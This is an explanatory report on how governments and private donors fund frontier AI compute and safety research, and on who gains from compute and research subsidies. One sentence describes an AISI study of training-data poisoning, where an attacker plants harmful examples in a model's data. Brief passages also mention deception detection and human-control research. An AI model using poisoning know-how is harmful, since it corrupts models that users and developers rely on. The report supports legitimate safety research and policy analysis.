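# Public support for frontier AI that funds safety work without favouring the largest developers

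## What is public support for frontier AI, and what would it mean to favour a developer?

Public support for frontier AI is the money, computing power and tax relief that governments give to those who build, study or test the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of it goes to companies, some to universities and non-profit groups, and some to governments' own institutes. Governments give it to make AI safer, grow their economies, increase the number of scientists able to work on the technology, and rely less on foreign suppliers.

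Only a few companies can train a frontier model. A government that wants to pay for safety work (research, testing and engineering meant to reduce the harm an AI system could do) will therefore find that the organisations with the best access to the most capable models are already ahead. Whether paying them widens their lead depends on how the support is designed and on what "favouring" a developer means.

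### Frontier models and the organisations around them

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections (the model's "weights") to reduce its errors. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model for particular uses. Answering users also takes computing power, and it takes more now that many models work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

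The three technical inputs to AI are computing power (compute), data and algorithms, and all three need skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments take a special interest in compute. Chips are physical, so officials can count them, measure their output and decide who uses them. Datasets and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them and many people can use them at once. Performance also improves fairly predictably as developers apply more compute, so access to chips gives a developer a real advantage.

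A handful of firms dominate the design of the chips, their manufacture and the supply of chipmaking machines. Nvidia sells most of the best-known chips, while Google and Amazon have their own designs. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave install chips in data centres and rent them out by the hour. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

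Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta are the five developers with the most compute. Together they probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone had an estimated 10 to 15 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, while Google mostly owns its compute and rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI. A payment to a "cloud company" can therefore go to a firm that rents compute to a developer, competes with it, or does both.

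Smaller developers and universities work far below this scale. They can study efficient methods and smaller models, but according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), groups without industrial compute often cannot reproduce or check claims about frontier systems. Non-profit safety groups have a related problem. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, gets model access and usage credits from the companies whose models it studies. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also need compute. The tests in AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use changes how capable it appears, so an evaluator with little compute can underestimate a model.

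Any scheme that treats the largest developers differently also needs a legal definition of them. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An analysis for the California Assembly records that amendments had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, so the cutoff for "large" was partly negotiated. The compute threshold has a different weakness because, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out, developers now get much of their improvement from techniques that the usual ways of counting training compute often miss.

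### The forms support can take

Trade law offers a starting definition of public support. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US government handbook, describes a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government that provides a benefit. A government that lends at the market rate, or buys software at a fair price, makes a contribution but provides little benefit. The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* covers most of the forms of support below, including tax that a government chooses not to collect.

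- Grants: the government pays for a project and does not ask for the money back.
- Allocations of public compute: it gives researchers or companies time on machines that it owns or funds.
- Vouchers: it gives users credit to spend with private cloud companies.
- Tax credits: it reduces a company's tax bill in return for spending of a certain kind, such as research.
- Loans: it lends on easier terms than a bank would, or promises to repay a bank if the borrower fails.
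- Equity stakes: it buys part of a company, and shares in later profits or losses.
- Purchase contracts: it commits to buying a product or service, which gives the seller a guaranteed customer.
- Prizes: it pays whoever first reaches a stated result, and nothing to those who try and fail.

Vouchers and public allocations both give researchers computing time, but the credit from a voucher goes to an existing cloud provider. Davies and Vipra (2025) count both as "public compute" in *Computing Commons*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. They see vouchers as a good way to support small AI companies, but one that risks "simply subsidising incumbent companies". The choice may also affect which models scientists use. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) found that credits were associated with lower use of open-weight models, whose weights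 anyone can download, and allocations of public infrastructure with higher use. These are correlations, and researchers who apply for credits may have had different plans from the start.

Safety is rarely the only purpose of such schemes. The US National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared computing and data, has four explicit aims, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026): spurring innovation, diversifying the talent base, improving capacity and advancing trustworthy AI. CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in California's law, is supposed to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". These aims can conflict. Davies and Vipra note the tension between national competitiveness and a wider range of public-interest uses. A government has reason to put its chips in one place if it wants a national champion, but to spread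 them out if it wants broad scientific access. Safety work could justify either approach, depending on whether it needs a frontier model.

### Why markets may supply too little safety work

A developer that releases an unsafe model does not pay for all the damage. If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as an ordinary market failure. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a competitor that does not.

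Safety work also benefits others who did not pay for it. When one laboratory publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use the method without sharing the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) connects this to the standard case for research grants, that basic research has large spillovers and high upfront costs. The argument is weaker for small refinements that make a product easier to sell, because the developer can recover those costs from its customers. Developers may also wait for one another to fund safety work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes free-riding that leaves safety underfunded even when everyone involved agrees it is worthwhile.

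An AI provider can underinvest in safety even when accidents do not harm outsiders. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each agency then bargains over its access fee, decides on any extra safety training of its own, and competes for customers. Suppose a round of safety training would cost the provider $10 million and save the agencies $16 million in accidents. If bargaining gives the provider half of that saving, it would collect $8 million and lose $2 million, so it does not do the training, although the industry would have been $6 million better off. The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The model covers everyday errors such as bad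 legal advice and excludes catastrophic risks.

Nobody has measured how large the shortfall is. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other industries. One company, Anthropic, has since reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The company called this conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. It also cautioned that some safety research relies more on people than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. The figure cannot show whether 6 percent is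 too little, but it does show that a developer pays for some safety work unprompted, and that the line between safety and capability work depends on how the work is counted. Both facts will matter to any government that wants to fund safety work that would not otherwise happen.

Even if the shortfall is real, it does not follow that a government should pay the largest developers, or anyone else. In Tsoy's model, the remedy is a minimum safety standard, which raises safety investment but can cut profits enough to slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers compulsory insurance, which could push insurers or AI companies to fund safety research jointly, but it still regards public grants as essential.

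If the government funds safety work, it must still decide who receives the money. A large developer has the unreleased models, engineers and chips, but protecting its product gives it a reason to keep useful findings to itself. A university is more likely to publish but may never get access to the model it needs to study. A non-profit or government institute can test other organisations' models if it has access and enough compute. The market-failure argument supports more safety work, but the choice of recipient depends on which particular organisations can do that work best and will share the results.

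### Three meanings of favouring

People who complain that a scheme favours the largest developers may mean that those companies receive most of the money, that they gain an advantage over their rivals, or that it becomes harder for newcomers to enter the market. These effects don't always occur together.

A hypothetical country has two developers. The large one spends $900 million a year on training models, and the small one spends $100 million. A third company, the entrant, would need $100 million to start. The government has $100 million for safety work and is considering three designs for funding it.

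Under the research design, the large developer receives $80 million and the small one $20 million. Both spend all of it on safety research that they would not otherwise have done, and publish the results. Although the large developer receives most of the money, its training budget is still nine times its rival's, and the entrant's costs have not changed.

Under the testing design, the large developer receives $40 million and the small one $60 million. The large developer had already set aside $40 million of its own for the same tests, so it moves that money into training, raising its training budget to $940 million. The small developer had planned no tests, so it spends its whole grant on new work and its training budget doesn't change. The large developer's lead in training spending therefore grows by $40 million, even though it received the smaller grant.

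Under the certificate design, each developer receives $50 million, exactly the cost of earning a new safety certificate. Business customers then stop buying models that lack one. Neither developer gains an advantage over the other. The entrant could not apply for the funding because it had no model on sale, and it now needs $150 million to start.

| Design | Large developer's share of the money | Its training budget, as a multiple of the small developer's | Entrant's cost to start |
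|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | none | 9.0 | $100 million |
| Research | 80% | 9.0 | $100 million |
| Testing | 40% | 9.4 | $100 million |
| Certificate | 50% | 9.0 | $150 million |

Real schemes will usually mix these effects, and a company that pulls ahead of its rivals may well make entry harder too. Still, the distinction affects what evidence is needed. A list of grants can show who received the money, but it can mislead about who gained, because a voucher issued to a university becomes revenue for a cloud company, and price changes may then pass the gain to someone else. Finding out whether a developer gained on its rivals, or whether a newcomer gave up, requires estimating what would have happened without the scheme. A government might reasonably accept a lopsided list of recipients, as in the research design, if the work needs models that only the largest developers have and the results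 become public. It would have much less reason to accept the testing design, where $40 million of its safety budget bought no additional safety work.

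## What do existing public schemes fund, and who receives the support?

The main public compute schemes of late 2026 fund scientific research and domestic start-ups, and safety work is one of several permitted uses. Most recipients are universities and small companies. In the United States and Britain, the largest AI and chip companies take part mainly as suppliers, selling or donating machines, cloud credits and models. Government safety institutes spend their whole budgets on safety, but those budgets are small.

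Davies and Vipra sort public compute into four families:

- General-purpose direct provision: the government builds supercomputers that serve many kinds of science.
- AI-focused direct provision: it provides machines suited to training and running AI models.
- Decentralised provision: it supports a network of smaller data centres, which may be public or private.
- Market-based provision: it gives users vouchers or subsidies to spend with commercial suppliers.

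They list AI safety research as a strength only of AI-focused provision. In practice, the types of provision can overlap, since a scheme that runs its own machines may also give out credits for private clouds.

### General-purpose supercomputers

The US Department of Energy runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne. These machines now support the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission, with more than 15 agencies taking part (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so the total may overstate the new money available.

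Individual funding rounds have been much smaller. The department awarded more than $320 million in December 2025, partly for a cloud platform that shares AI models and scientific data, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In March 2026, it invited applications for another $293 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026).

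Of the first 278 projects from that call, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 (7 percent) and non-profits four, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). But 157 of the 342 institutions taking part are companies, more than any other type. The rules probably explain some of the gap, because teams applying for the larger grants, worth $6 million to $15 million over three years, must include both a national laboratory and an industry partner, according to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*. The department counted institutions and not dollars, so nobody can yet work out the companies' share of the money. Selection only opens negotiations, and the department can still withdraw.

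Companies also provide support. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis consortium, including computing credits, access to AI models, staff expertise and some direct funding. AMD is a partner on one of the department's new supercomputers, and Oracle and Nvidia are partners on two others, according to a U.S. Department of Energy (2026) presentation.

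None of the 18 research challenges that the White House listed in July concerns the safety of AI systems. Several would use AI against other dangers, for example to detect a biological attack or trace nuclear material. That work could be valuable, but counting it as safety work would badly overstate a government's spending on AI safety.

Europe's main general-purpose scheme is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for researchers across the continent to share. The EU pays half the cost and its member states pay the other half. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts the budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers apply for time and pay nothing. Companies can also apply if they commit to publishing their results, which makes it harder for them to use public machines for private product development.

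The EU added a programme of AI Factories in late 2024. Each factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with support for the start-ups and researchers who use it. The EU planned to have 15 by 2026 and to buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed larger "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help build them. Nagar and Eaves report that the AI Factories prioritise fields such as health and manufacturing, but they mention no share for safety.

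### Public machines for AI research

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science. Researchers apply to a single programme for time on government supercomputers, commercial cloud credits, datasets and access to AI models. Partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF decided to make it permanent (Government Executive, 2026).

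According to Davies and Vipra, the federal government put $30 million into the NAIRR pilot and private partners put in $80 million. Companies and other private donors therefore supplied nearly three-quarters of the public scheme's resources, and critics question whether cloud companies should have that role. In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves calculated that NAIRR's total capacity equalled roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they thought too little for the country's researchers.

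In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the permanent NAIRR programme. Its staff will operate the application portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. The money covers [operations but not research or the purchase of machines], according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR's capacity still depends on what agencies and companies contribute. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asked for $655 million for AI of all kinds, about a third less than the $965 million in its plan for 2025. The request supports moving NAIRR beyond the pilot, but its plans for AI infrastructure don't state what that would cost.

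Any researcher or educator at a US university, non-profit or public agency can apply to the NAIRR pilot, as can start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Reviewers decide on applications each month, and successful projects get resources for 12 months, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. By September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, Bruch reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

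NAIRR is closer to a safety scheme than Genesis is. Its official goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust" (interpretability is the study of how a model produces its answers). The pilot's call for proposals also grouped safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of five subject areas, alongside cancer treatment, farming and infrastructure, manufacturing, and the environment. But it reserved no share of the computing for any area, so a month with many strong cancer proposals could leave less for safety. The published totals do not separate safety projects from cancer projects.

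NSF also pays for AI models directly. It says it committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project in which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI will build fully open models for scientists. Open models can help safety researchers, who can inspect them without a developer's permission, but the project's stated purpose is to speed up discovery in fields like biology and materials science.

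Britain's closest equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts investment in the Bristol machine and a smaller one at Cambridge at about £350 million by 2030. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* sets out up to £2 billion for public compute, including a further £1 billion or more to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by the same year. Such promises can change, as happened when an earlier government plan for a £900 million supercomputer stalled. The roadmap later offered up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

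AIRR's managers allocate "GPU hours", each of which is one AI chip running for one hour. The sizes vary enormously:

| Route | GPU hours | Who could apply | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | Researchers at any UK organisation | Open |
| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | Open |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | Larger research teams and partnerships | Closed in January |
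| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Projects in chosen areas of AI for science | Closed in July |

Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* named fusion, medical research and quantum technologies among the priority areas for the largest awards, but did not name AI safety. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) records that this route closed on 17 July, and by November the government listed only Gateway and Rapid Access. A university safety team that applied then could get at most 10,000 chip-hours, enough to run about five chips for three months. This is plenty for a first experiment on a small model but far too little to train a large one.

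In its roadmap, however, the UK government promises "dedicated compute access" to its own testing institute, AISI. This is the clearest commitment to set aside compute for safety in any of the large compute schemes, but it does not specify an amount, and it benefits the government's own researchers first. One result is a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, AISI ran the study on Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. A leading developer can thus take part in publicly supported safety research without being the main recipient of the compute.

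### Britain's investment in start-ups

The £500 million Sovereign AI unit, which the British government launched on 16 April 2026, uses some of the same machines to build up domestic AI companies and reduce the country's reliance on a few foreign ones. It invests in start-ups as a venture capital fund would, and can offer them computing time, quick visa decisions and help winning early government contracts.

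The UK's Sovereign AI unit made its first equity investment in Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of chips work together. Six other companies received time on AIRR: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Computer Weekly's *UK's Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* reports that their fields include biology, simulated worlds and national security. The unit was also talking to about 30 more firms. A start-up can receive up to a million GPU hours, enough to occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly eight days. The UK government says that normally only the biggest technology companies have this kind of support.

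The state may get something in return for its support. Cosine, which builds AI coding tools, received 500,000 GPU hours, and the unit secured an option to join the company's next funding round, according to Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*. But Davies and Vipra's survey of public compute schemes found that few governments asked for equity or a share of profits. The most common condition was open publication.

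Sovereign AI has not announced a share of its funding for safety. It does have an interest in safety as a customer, and says it is looking for ways to reduce the operational risk of AI agents through monitoring and controls. In the same call, it asks for solutions that support fast adoption of agents, so a company that responded could reasonably describe the same work as safety research or as product development.

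### Networks of data centres, subsidies and vouchers

China has gone furthest with decentralised provision of computing power. Its national computing network, begun in 2021, links data centres and supercomputers so that users can buy computing power much as they buy electricity. Nagar and Eaves report that Chinese cities have also opened more than 30 AI computing centres. Universities and companies both use these facilities, and large companies are not excluded. Huawei, for example, trained some of its Pangu models on supercomputers at the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory.

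Several Chinese cities also offer vouchers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) reported that, as of October 2024, these cut the cost of computing by 40 to 50 percent for AI start-ups and researchers. Each city sets its own terms, and eligibility often depends on location. Because a voucher covers only part of the bill, it is worth most to a company that can already afford the rest. China's conditions of access also include registration requirements for large language models. Registration gives officials some control over which models developers release, but it does not set aside any of the money for safety research.

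India combines the two approaches. Its government has planned about $600 million in subsidies for AI chips, with a ban on reselling the computing power, and supports a network of small data centres. Japan relies more on its domestic industry. Its economy ministry has subsidised cloud companies that buy AI chips, and its GENIAC programme, which began in 2024, helps Japanese developers pay for the computing to train models. Both countries present these schemes mainly as support for a domestic AI industry.

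### Public schemes beside private spending

Private investment plans are several times larger than public ones, even in Britain, which hosts few frontier developers. In September 2025, NVIDIA and its partners said they would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres with up to 120,000 of NVIDIA's newer chips (NVIDIA, 2025). Those maximums are more than five times the funding in the government's compute roadmap and 22 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI. AMD has since pledged up to £2 billion over five years, and the cloud company Nebius about £1.7 billion. These are announcements and upper limits, so the final sums may be lower. Davies and Vipra noted that companies and investors in the United States had pledged hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure by early 2025. By comparison, federal agencies have committed about $5 billion to Genesis.

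Public compute on the scale of Isambard-AI will not create a new competitor at the frontier. If each of its chips performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated speed, the whole machine would need about a year and a half to carry out the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California law. A start-up that used a million GPU hours on a single model would reach about 1.4 percent of that threshold.

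Public compute can still do a lot for research. Most of the academics and start-ups that Davies and Vipra's interviewees described needed small clusters of chips and technical help rather than a giant machine. The same is true of much safety work, including experiments on small and open-weight models. Studying unreleased frontier models still requires a developer's permission.

### Money for safety itself

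AISI is the best-funded government body that tests frontier models. According to an opinion article in Mint, it received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. The £500 million for Sovereign AI would cover AISI's annual budget for more than seven years. AISI also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which opened in 2025 with more than £15 million from public and private funders for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

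A private donor has now promised British safety researchers support on a similar scale. On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years, as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported. That is $50 million a year, which is five times the American institute's budget and, at $1.30 to the pound, more than half of AISI's. These comparisons somewhat overstate Nvidia's support, because researchers can't hire staff with computing time and the company put its own value on the gift.

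All of the computing is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, a share that no large public scheme can match. Most will go to the wider British research community. The rest will go to Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, which the University of Oxford and University College London lead. But NVIDIA describes SOFAIR's work as exploring new open-source AI architectures and more accessible ways to develop and deploy AI. Some of that work could make models more capable without making them safer, so even a fund with "safety" in its title needs someone to check how recipients use it.

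Nvidia will pay for the computing through British cloud companies that are already its partners, but it has yet to choose them or agree terms. Some of the research will use Nvidia's security software, and the company also plans to invest in five British start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). One of them is Prima Mente, which already has public computing time from Sovereign AI on a machine that uses Nvidia chips. Nvidia therefore has a commercial interest in how British researchers work and can set conditions that a public funder would have to justify to taxpayers, though this doesn't make the research less useful.

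| Scheme | Main goals | Main recipients | Share reserved for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Research access, skills, trustworthy AI | Universities, non-profits, some small firms | None; safety is one of several subject areas |
| Genesis Mission (US) | Faster science, energy, national security | Universities and national laboratories, with company partners | None stated |
| EuroHPC and AI Factories (EU) | Science, European industry | Researchers, public bodies, start-ups | None stated |
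| AIRR (UK) | Research, economic growth | Researchers, small firms, AISI | Dedicated access for AISI; amount not stated |
| Sovereign AI (UK) | Domestic AI companies, national security | Start-ups | None stated |
| City vouchers (China) | Domestic AI industry | Start-ups, researchers | None stated |
| AISI (UK) | Testing and research on AI risks | Its own staff, outside researchers | All |
| Nvidia pledge (private) | Safety and security of AI agents | UK researchers | All |

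## Who gains when compute or research is subsidised?

The recipient of a subsidy does not always keep its full value. If a government gives universities computing vouchers and cloud companies then raise their prices, the companies gain part of the vouchers' value. Economists call the final division of the gain the subsidy's incidence. It depends mainly on how easily supply can grow, which differs a lot between chips, cloud services and safety researchers.

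### How buyers and suppliers split a subsidy

An elasticity measures how strongly a quantity responds to a price. If the supply elasticity (S) is 0.5, suppliers offer 0.5 percent more when the price rises by 1 percent. If the demand elasticity (D, written here as a positive number) is 1.5, buyers want 1.5 percent more when the price falls by 1 percent.

Suppose the government pays 1 percent of the price of every hour of computing, and suppliers' prices then rise by x percent. Suppliers offer S × x percent more hours. Buyers now pay (1 − x) percent less, so they want D × (1 − x) percent more. In a competitive market, the price settles where the two increases match:

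S × x = D × (1 − x), which gives x = D/(S + D)

Suppliers therefore gain D/(S + D) of the subsidy, and buyers keep S/(S + D). The side that responds less to price gets more of the money. The split is the same whether the government pays the buyers or the suppliers, because the price adjusts either way.

In a hypothetical market, buyers rent a billion chip-hours a year at $10 each, and the government subsidises every hour by 10 cents, at a cost of about $100 million. If the elasticity of supply (S) is 0.5 and the elasticity of demand (D) is 1.5, suppliers gain 75 percent of the subsidy. They receive 7.5 cents more per hour, and buyers pay 2.5 cents less. Buyers use 3.75 million more hours, so each extra hour costs taxpayers about $27. If S is 3 instead, suppliers gain 33 percent of the subsidy, use grows by 10 million hours, and each extra hour costs taxpayers about $10.

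Most research schemes reach a small fraction of buyers. If the government offers the same discount to only 1 percent of them, with S back at 0.5, the market price rises by less than a tenth of a cent. The recipients keep over 99 percent of their discount, and anyone who surveyed only them would conclude that the whole subsidy had reached researchers. But suppliers collect the price increase on all billion hours. For a public outlay of roughly $1 million, they receive about $750,000 more, nearly all of it from the 99 percent of buyers who get no discount.

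| Who gets the discount | S | Share of the discount recipients keep | Suppliers' gain per public dollar | Other buyers' loss per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 0.5 | 25% | 75 cents | none |
| All buyers | 3 | 67% | 33 cents | none |
| 1% of buyers | 0.5 | over 99% | about 75 cents | about 74 cents |

The subsidy also shifts computing from other buyers to the recipients. In the last case, the recipients use about 149,000 more hours and other buyers use about 111,000 fewer, so total use rises by only about 38,000 hours. A government that wants more safety research may be happy with that shift.

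These results assume a small subsidy, many competing suppliers, similar elasticities among buyers, and one price that moves until supply equals demand. S also depends on how long suppliers have to respond, because a supplier that can't add any chips this month may be able to double its output in two years.

The split changes if one chip maker can set its own price. Suppose each chip costs the same to make and demand follows a straight line. Under competition, buyers would keep the whole subsidy, but a monopolist raises its price by half the subsidy. For every public dollar, buyers gain 50 cents and the monopolist's profit grows by about a dollar, because it charges more per chip and sells more chips at a price above cost. These gains exceed the subsidy because the monopolist had been selling too few chips. With differently shaped demand, buyers may gain less than this, or much more.

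Nvidia has competitors, but in the quarter to October 2026 it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make, before research and other overheads. This estimate is based on its gross margin of 74.8 percent, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

A chip maker may also ration its supply. Nvidia said in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, and that it was honouring existing orders at the agreed prices even though its costs had risen. When a company holds its price down, a subsidy mostly lengthens the queue. The gain goes to customers already near the front, and a voucher is worth little to a university at the back. If a public buyer does get chips, other customers must wait longer for theirs.

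### Evidence from equipment and research subsidies

The economist Austan Goolsbee tested these ideas on older subsidies in two studies published in journals in 1998. *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, which first appeared as Goolsbee (1997), examined tax breaks for companies that buy equipment. Congress had changed these breaks repeatedly and favoured some types of equipment over others, so Goolsbee could compare their prices from 1962 to 1988. A 10 percent tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, and the increase lasted several years. Goolsbee estimated a short-run supply elasticity of about 1 and a demand elasticity above 1, which under the formula gives suppliers more than half of the subsidy.

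Some of that gain reached the suppliers' workers. *Investment Subsidies and Wages in Capital Goods Industries* (Goolsbee, 1998) used wage data from a large US household survey for 1979 to 1988 and found that a 10 percent credit raised the pay of workers who made equipment by an average of 2.5 to 3 percent relative to other factory workers.

Later work casts doubt on the price effect. Karl Whelan argued in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) that tax breaks coincided with changes in equipment makers' costs, and that the effect disappears after accounting for those costs. In *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* (2017), House, Mocanu and Shapiro reproduced Goolsbee's result with the original data, but found little sign that subsidies raised prices when they used revised data covering 1959 to 2009. A subsidy of one percentage point increased equipment purchases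 by about 2 percent and domestic production by about 1 percent, with imports making up much of the difference.

The newer evidence is stronger for equipment in general, but AI chips are unusual equipment. Goolsbee found the largest price increases for goods with long order backlogs and little competition from imports. A buyer who can't get enough advanced chips from Nvidia has few other suppliers, at home or abroad.

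The other 1998 study, Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, concerned research. Most research spending goes on salaries, so if the number of scientists can't grow quickly, extra money bids up their pay. Goolsbee compared federal research spending with scientists' wages in the same household survey and found that spending raised wages significantly, above all for specialists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, pay did not rise in the same way for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence.

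Goolsbee concluded that the higher wages could make standard estimates of what research subsidies achieve 30 to 50 percent too high. An apparent $100 million increase in research might then be worth only $67 million to $77 million at the old wages. The subsidies also harmed companies that received none. A computer manufacturer without federal funding, for example, had to pay its electrical engineers more because the government was funding research elsewhere.

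Other researchers have since confirmed the wage effect but disagree about how much it matters. The Dutch government covers part of the wages companies pay researchers through the tax system. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, followed Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004. They found that a 10 percent increase in the share of wages covered raised researchers' pay by about 2 percent at first and 2.4 percent in the long run.

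*The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment* (Thomson and Jensen, 2013) looked at the number of research workers in 25 wealthy countries instead of spending. Employment responded to subsidies slightly more than earlier studies had found for total spending, so little of the money can have gone into higher pay. A study of wealthy countries and French companies, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, contradicts Goolsbee's claim about crowding out. It used changes in defence research budgets to isolate the effect of public money, and found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to fund 4.3 percent more of their own. The increase came from additional jobs as well as higher labour costs.

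Research subsidies in general therefore seem to buy more research than Goolsbee feared. But these later studies average over whole industries and countries, while Goolsbee found the largest effects in narrow specialities that the government was funding heavily, and AI safety is also a narrow speciality.

### Chips and cloud computing

The supply of AI chips has grown very quickly from year to year. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier, although some of that growth may reflect higher prices. Supply is much less flexible from month to month, because Nvidia must order memory and manufacturing capacity years ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy them rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. A new voucher scheme will therefore have almost no effect on the number of chips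 available a month later.

Nvidia also has suppliers that can raise their prices. It expects its margin to dip to 71 or 72 percent because it is absorbing higher component costs, and it plans to revise its own prices in its next financial year. Part of a public computing grant can therefore pass through a cloud company and Nvidia to a component maker that the government did not intend to subsidise.

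Rising rental prices can reduce the computing time a research budget buys. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the cost of renting Nvidia's H200 chip rose 160 percent between January and October 2026. Rental costs rose 120 percent for the newer B200 and 35 percent for the older H100. A voucher for a fixed number of dollars therefore bought only 38 percent as many H200 hours in October as in January, while a researcher with an allocation in chip-hours on a government machine lost no computing time.

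Since then, some rental prices have fallen. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that in late November SpaceX, which also rents out chips, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays one executive's claim that some multi-year rents had fallen by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. But World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that the companies that publish rental indices still described prices as relatively stable, so the fall may be limited to certain sellers and contracts.

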